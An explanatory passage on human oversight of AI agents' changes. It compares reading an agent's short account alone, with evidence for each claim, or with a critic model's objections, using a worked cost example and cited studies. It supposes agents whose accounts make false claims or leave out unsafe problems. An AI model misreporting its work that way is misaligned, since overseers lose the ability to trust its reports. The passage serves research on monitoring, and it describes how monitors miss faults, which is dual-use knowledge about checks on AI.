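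People with limited time became better at judging the solutions written in the honest role, even though only the small model had taken part in the training. However, a model rewarded only for correct answers solved more of the problems. School mathematics is also a favourable case, since the whole argument fits on the page and every problem has a known answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) extends the aim from solutions to reasoning. Developers may not know in advance what a monitor will need to look for, so the method is meant to keep information about the model's output in the reasoning without targeting a particular kind of misbehaviour. It addresses reasoning that lacks the information a monitor needs, a problem that better monitors can't fix.

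### Three ways to use a short account

An overseer can read a short account on its own, examine the evidence behind each of its claims, or read it alongside a critique from an independent model. To compare these options, suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them unsafe, and each account takes a minute to read.

- With evidence, each account makes four claims, and checking each claim takes two minutes. Of the 50 bad changes, 30 have an account with a false claim, and the other 20 have an account that is true but leaves out the problem.
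- With a critic, another model reads every change. It objects to 80% of the unsafe ones and, mistakenly, to 10% of the safe ones. The overseer needs ten minutes to settle each of these 135 objections.

If the overseer always recognises a false claim or a sound objection, the totals are as follows:

| What the overseer reads | Hours of work | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| The account alone | 17 | 50 |
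| The account and the evidence for every claim | 150 | 20 |
| The account and any objections from the critic | 39 | 10 |
| Every change in full | 1,000 | 0 |

The critic looks best here because it is assumed to catch 80% of the faults. If it caught only 30%, the overseer would approve 35 unsafe changes, more than it would with the evidence. Using a critic also means that another model still has to read the 2,000 lines.

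Evidence helps an overseer catch false claims but is poor at exposing omissions. If an agent reports that the tests pass and links to their output, the overseer can quickly confirm this, but the output does not show that the tests don't cover the backups. A critic with access to the whole change could point that out.

An account on its own has the least experimental support of the three. Work by Steyvers and colleagues gives a reason to keep such an account short and have it state the system's confidence, but even then the overseer learns little about whether any particular answer is right.

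The evidence for linking claims to their sources is more encouraging, though mixed. It includes the factual questions in Fok and Weld's review and the verified quotations that helped judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people checked claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both, those who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, even when they were wrong. With any of these aids, average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who took longer were only slightly more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.1 between time and accuracy.

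The evidence for using critics is the most direct, and it includes Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique provided most of the benefit of a debate. That benefit depended on the judge checking what the critic said, so an objection should name the line at fault. An overseer can check "Line 1,412 deletes the backups" in a minute, but might have to read all 2,000 lines to check "This change seems risky."

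None of these experiments measured how often people wrongly approve an AI agent's work after reading the agent's own short report. A direct test could give overseers the same set of changes under each design, some with known faults, and record their mistakes and the time they spent.

Such a test would also show how much an overseer can infer when the critic has no objection. In the example, ten of the 865 changes that draw no objection are unsafe, so the risk falls from 5% to about 1.2%. With the weaker critic, it would fall only to about 3.9%. An organisation could estimate its own critic's catch rate by planting faults in copies of past changes, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.
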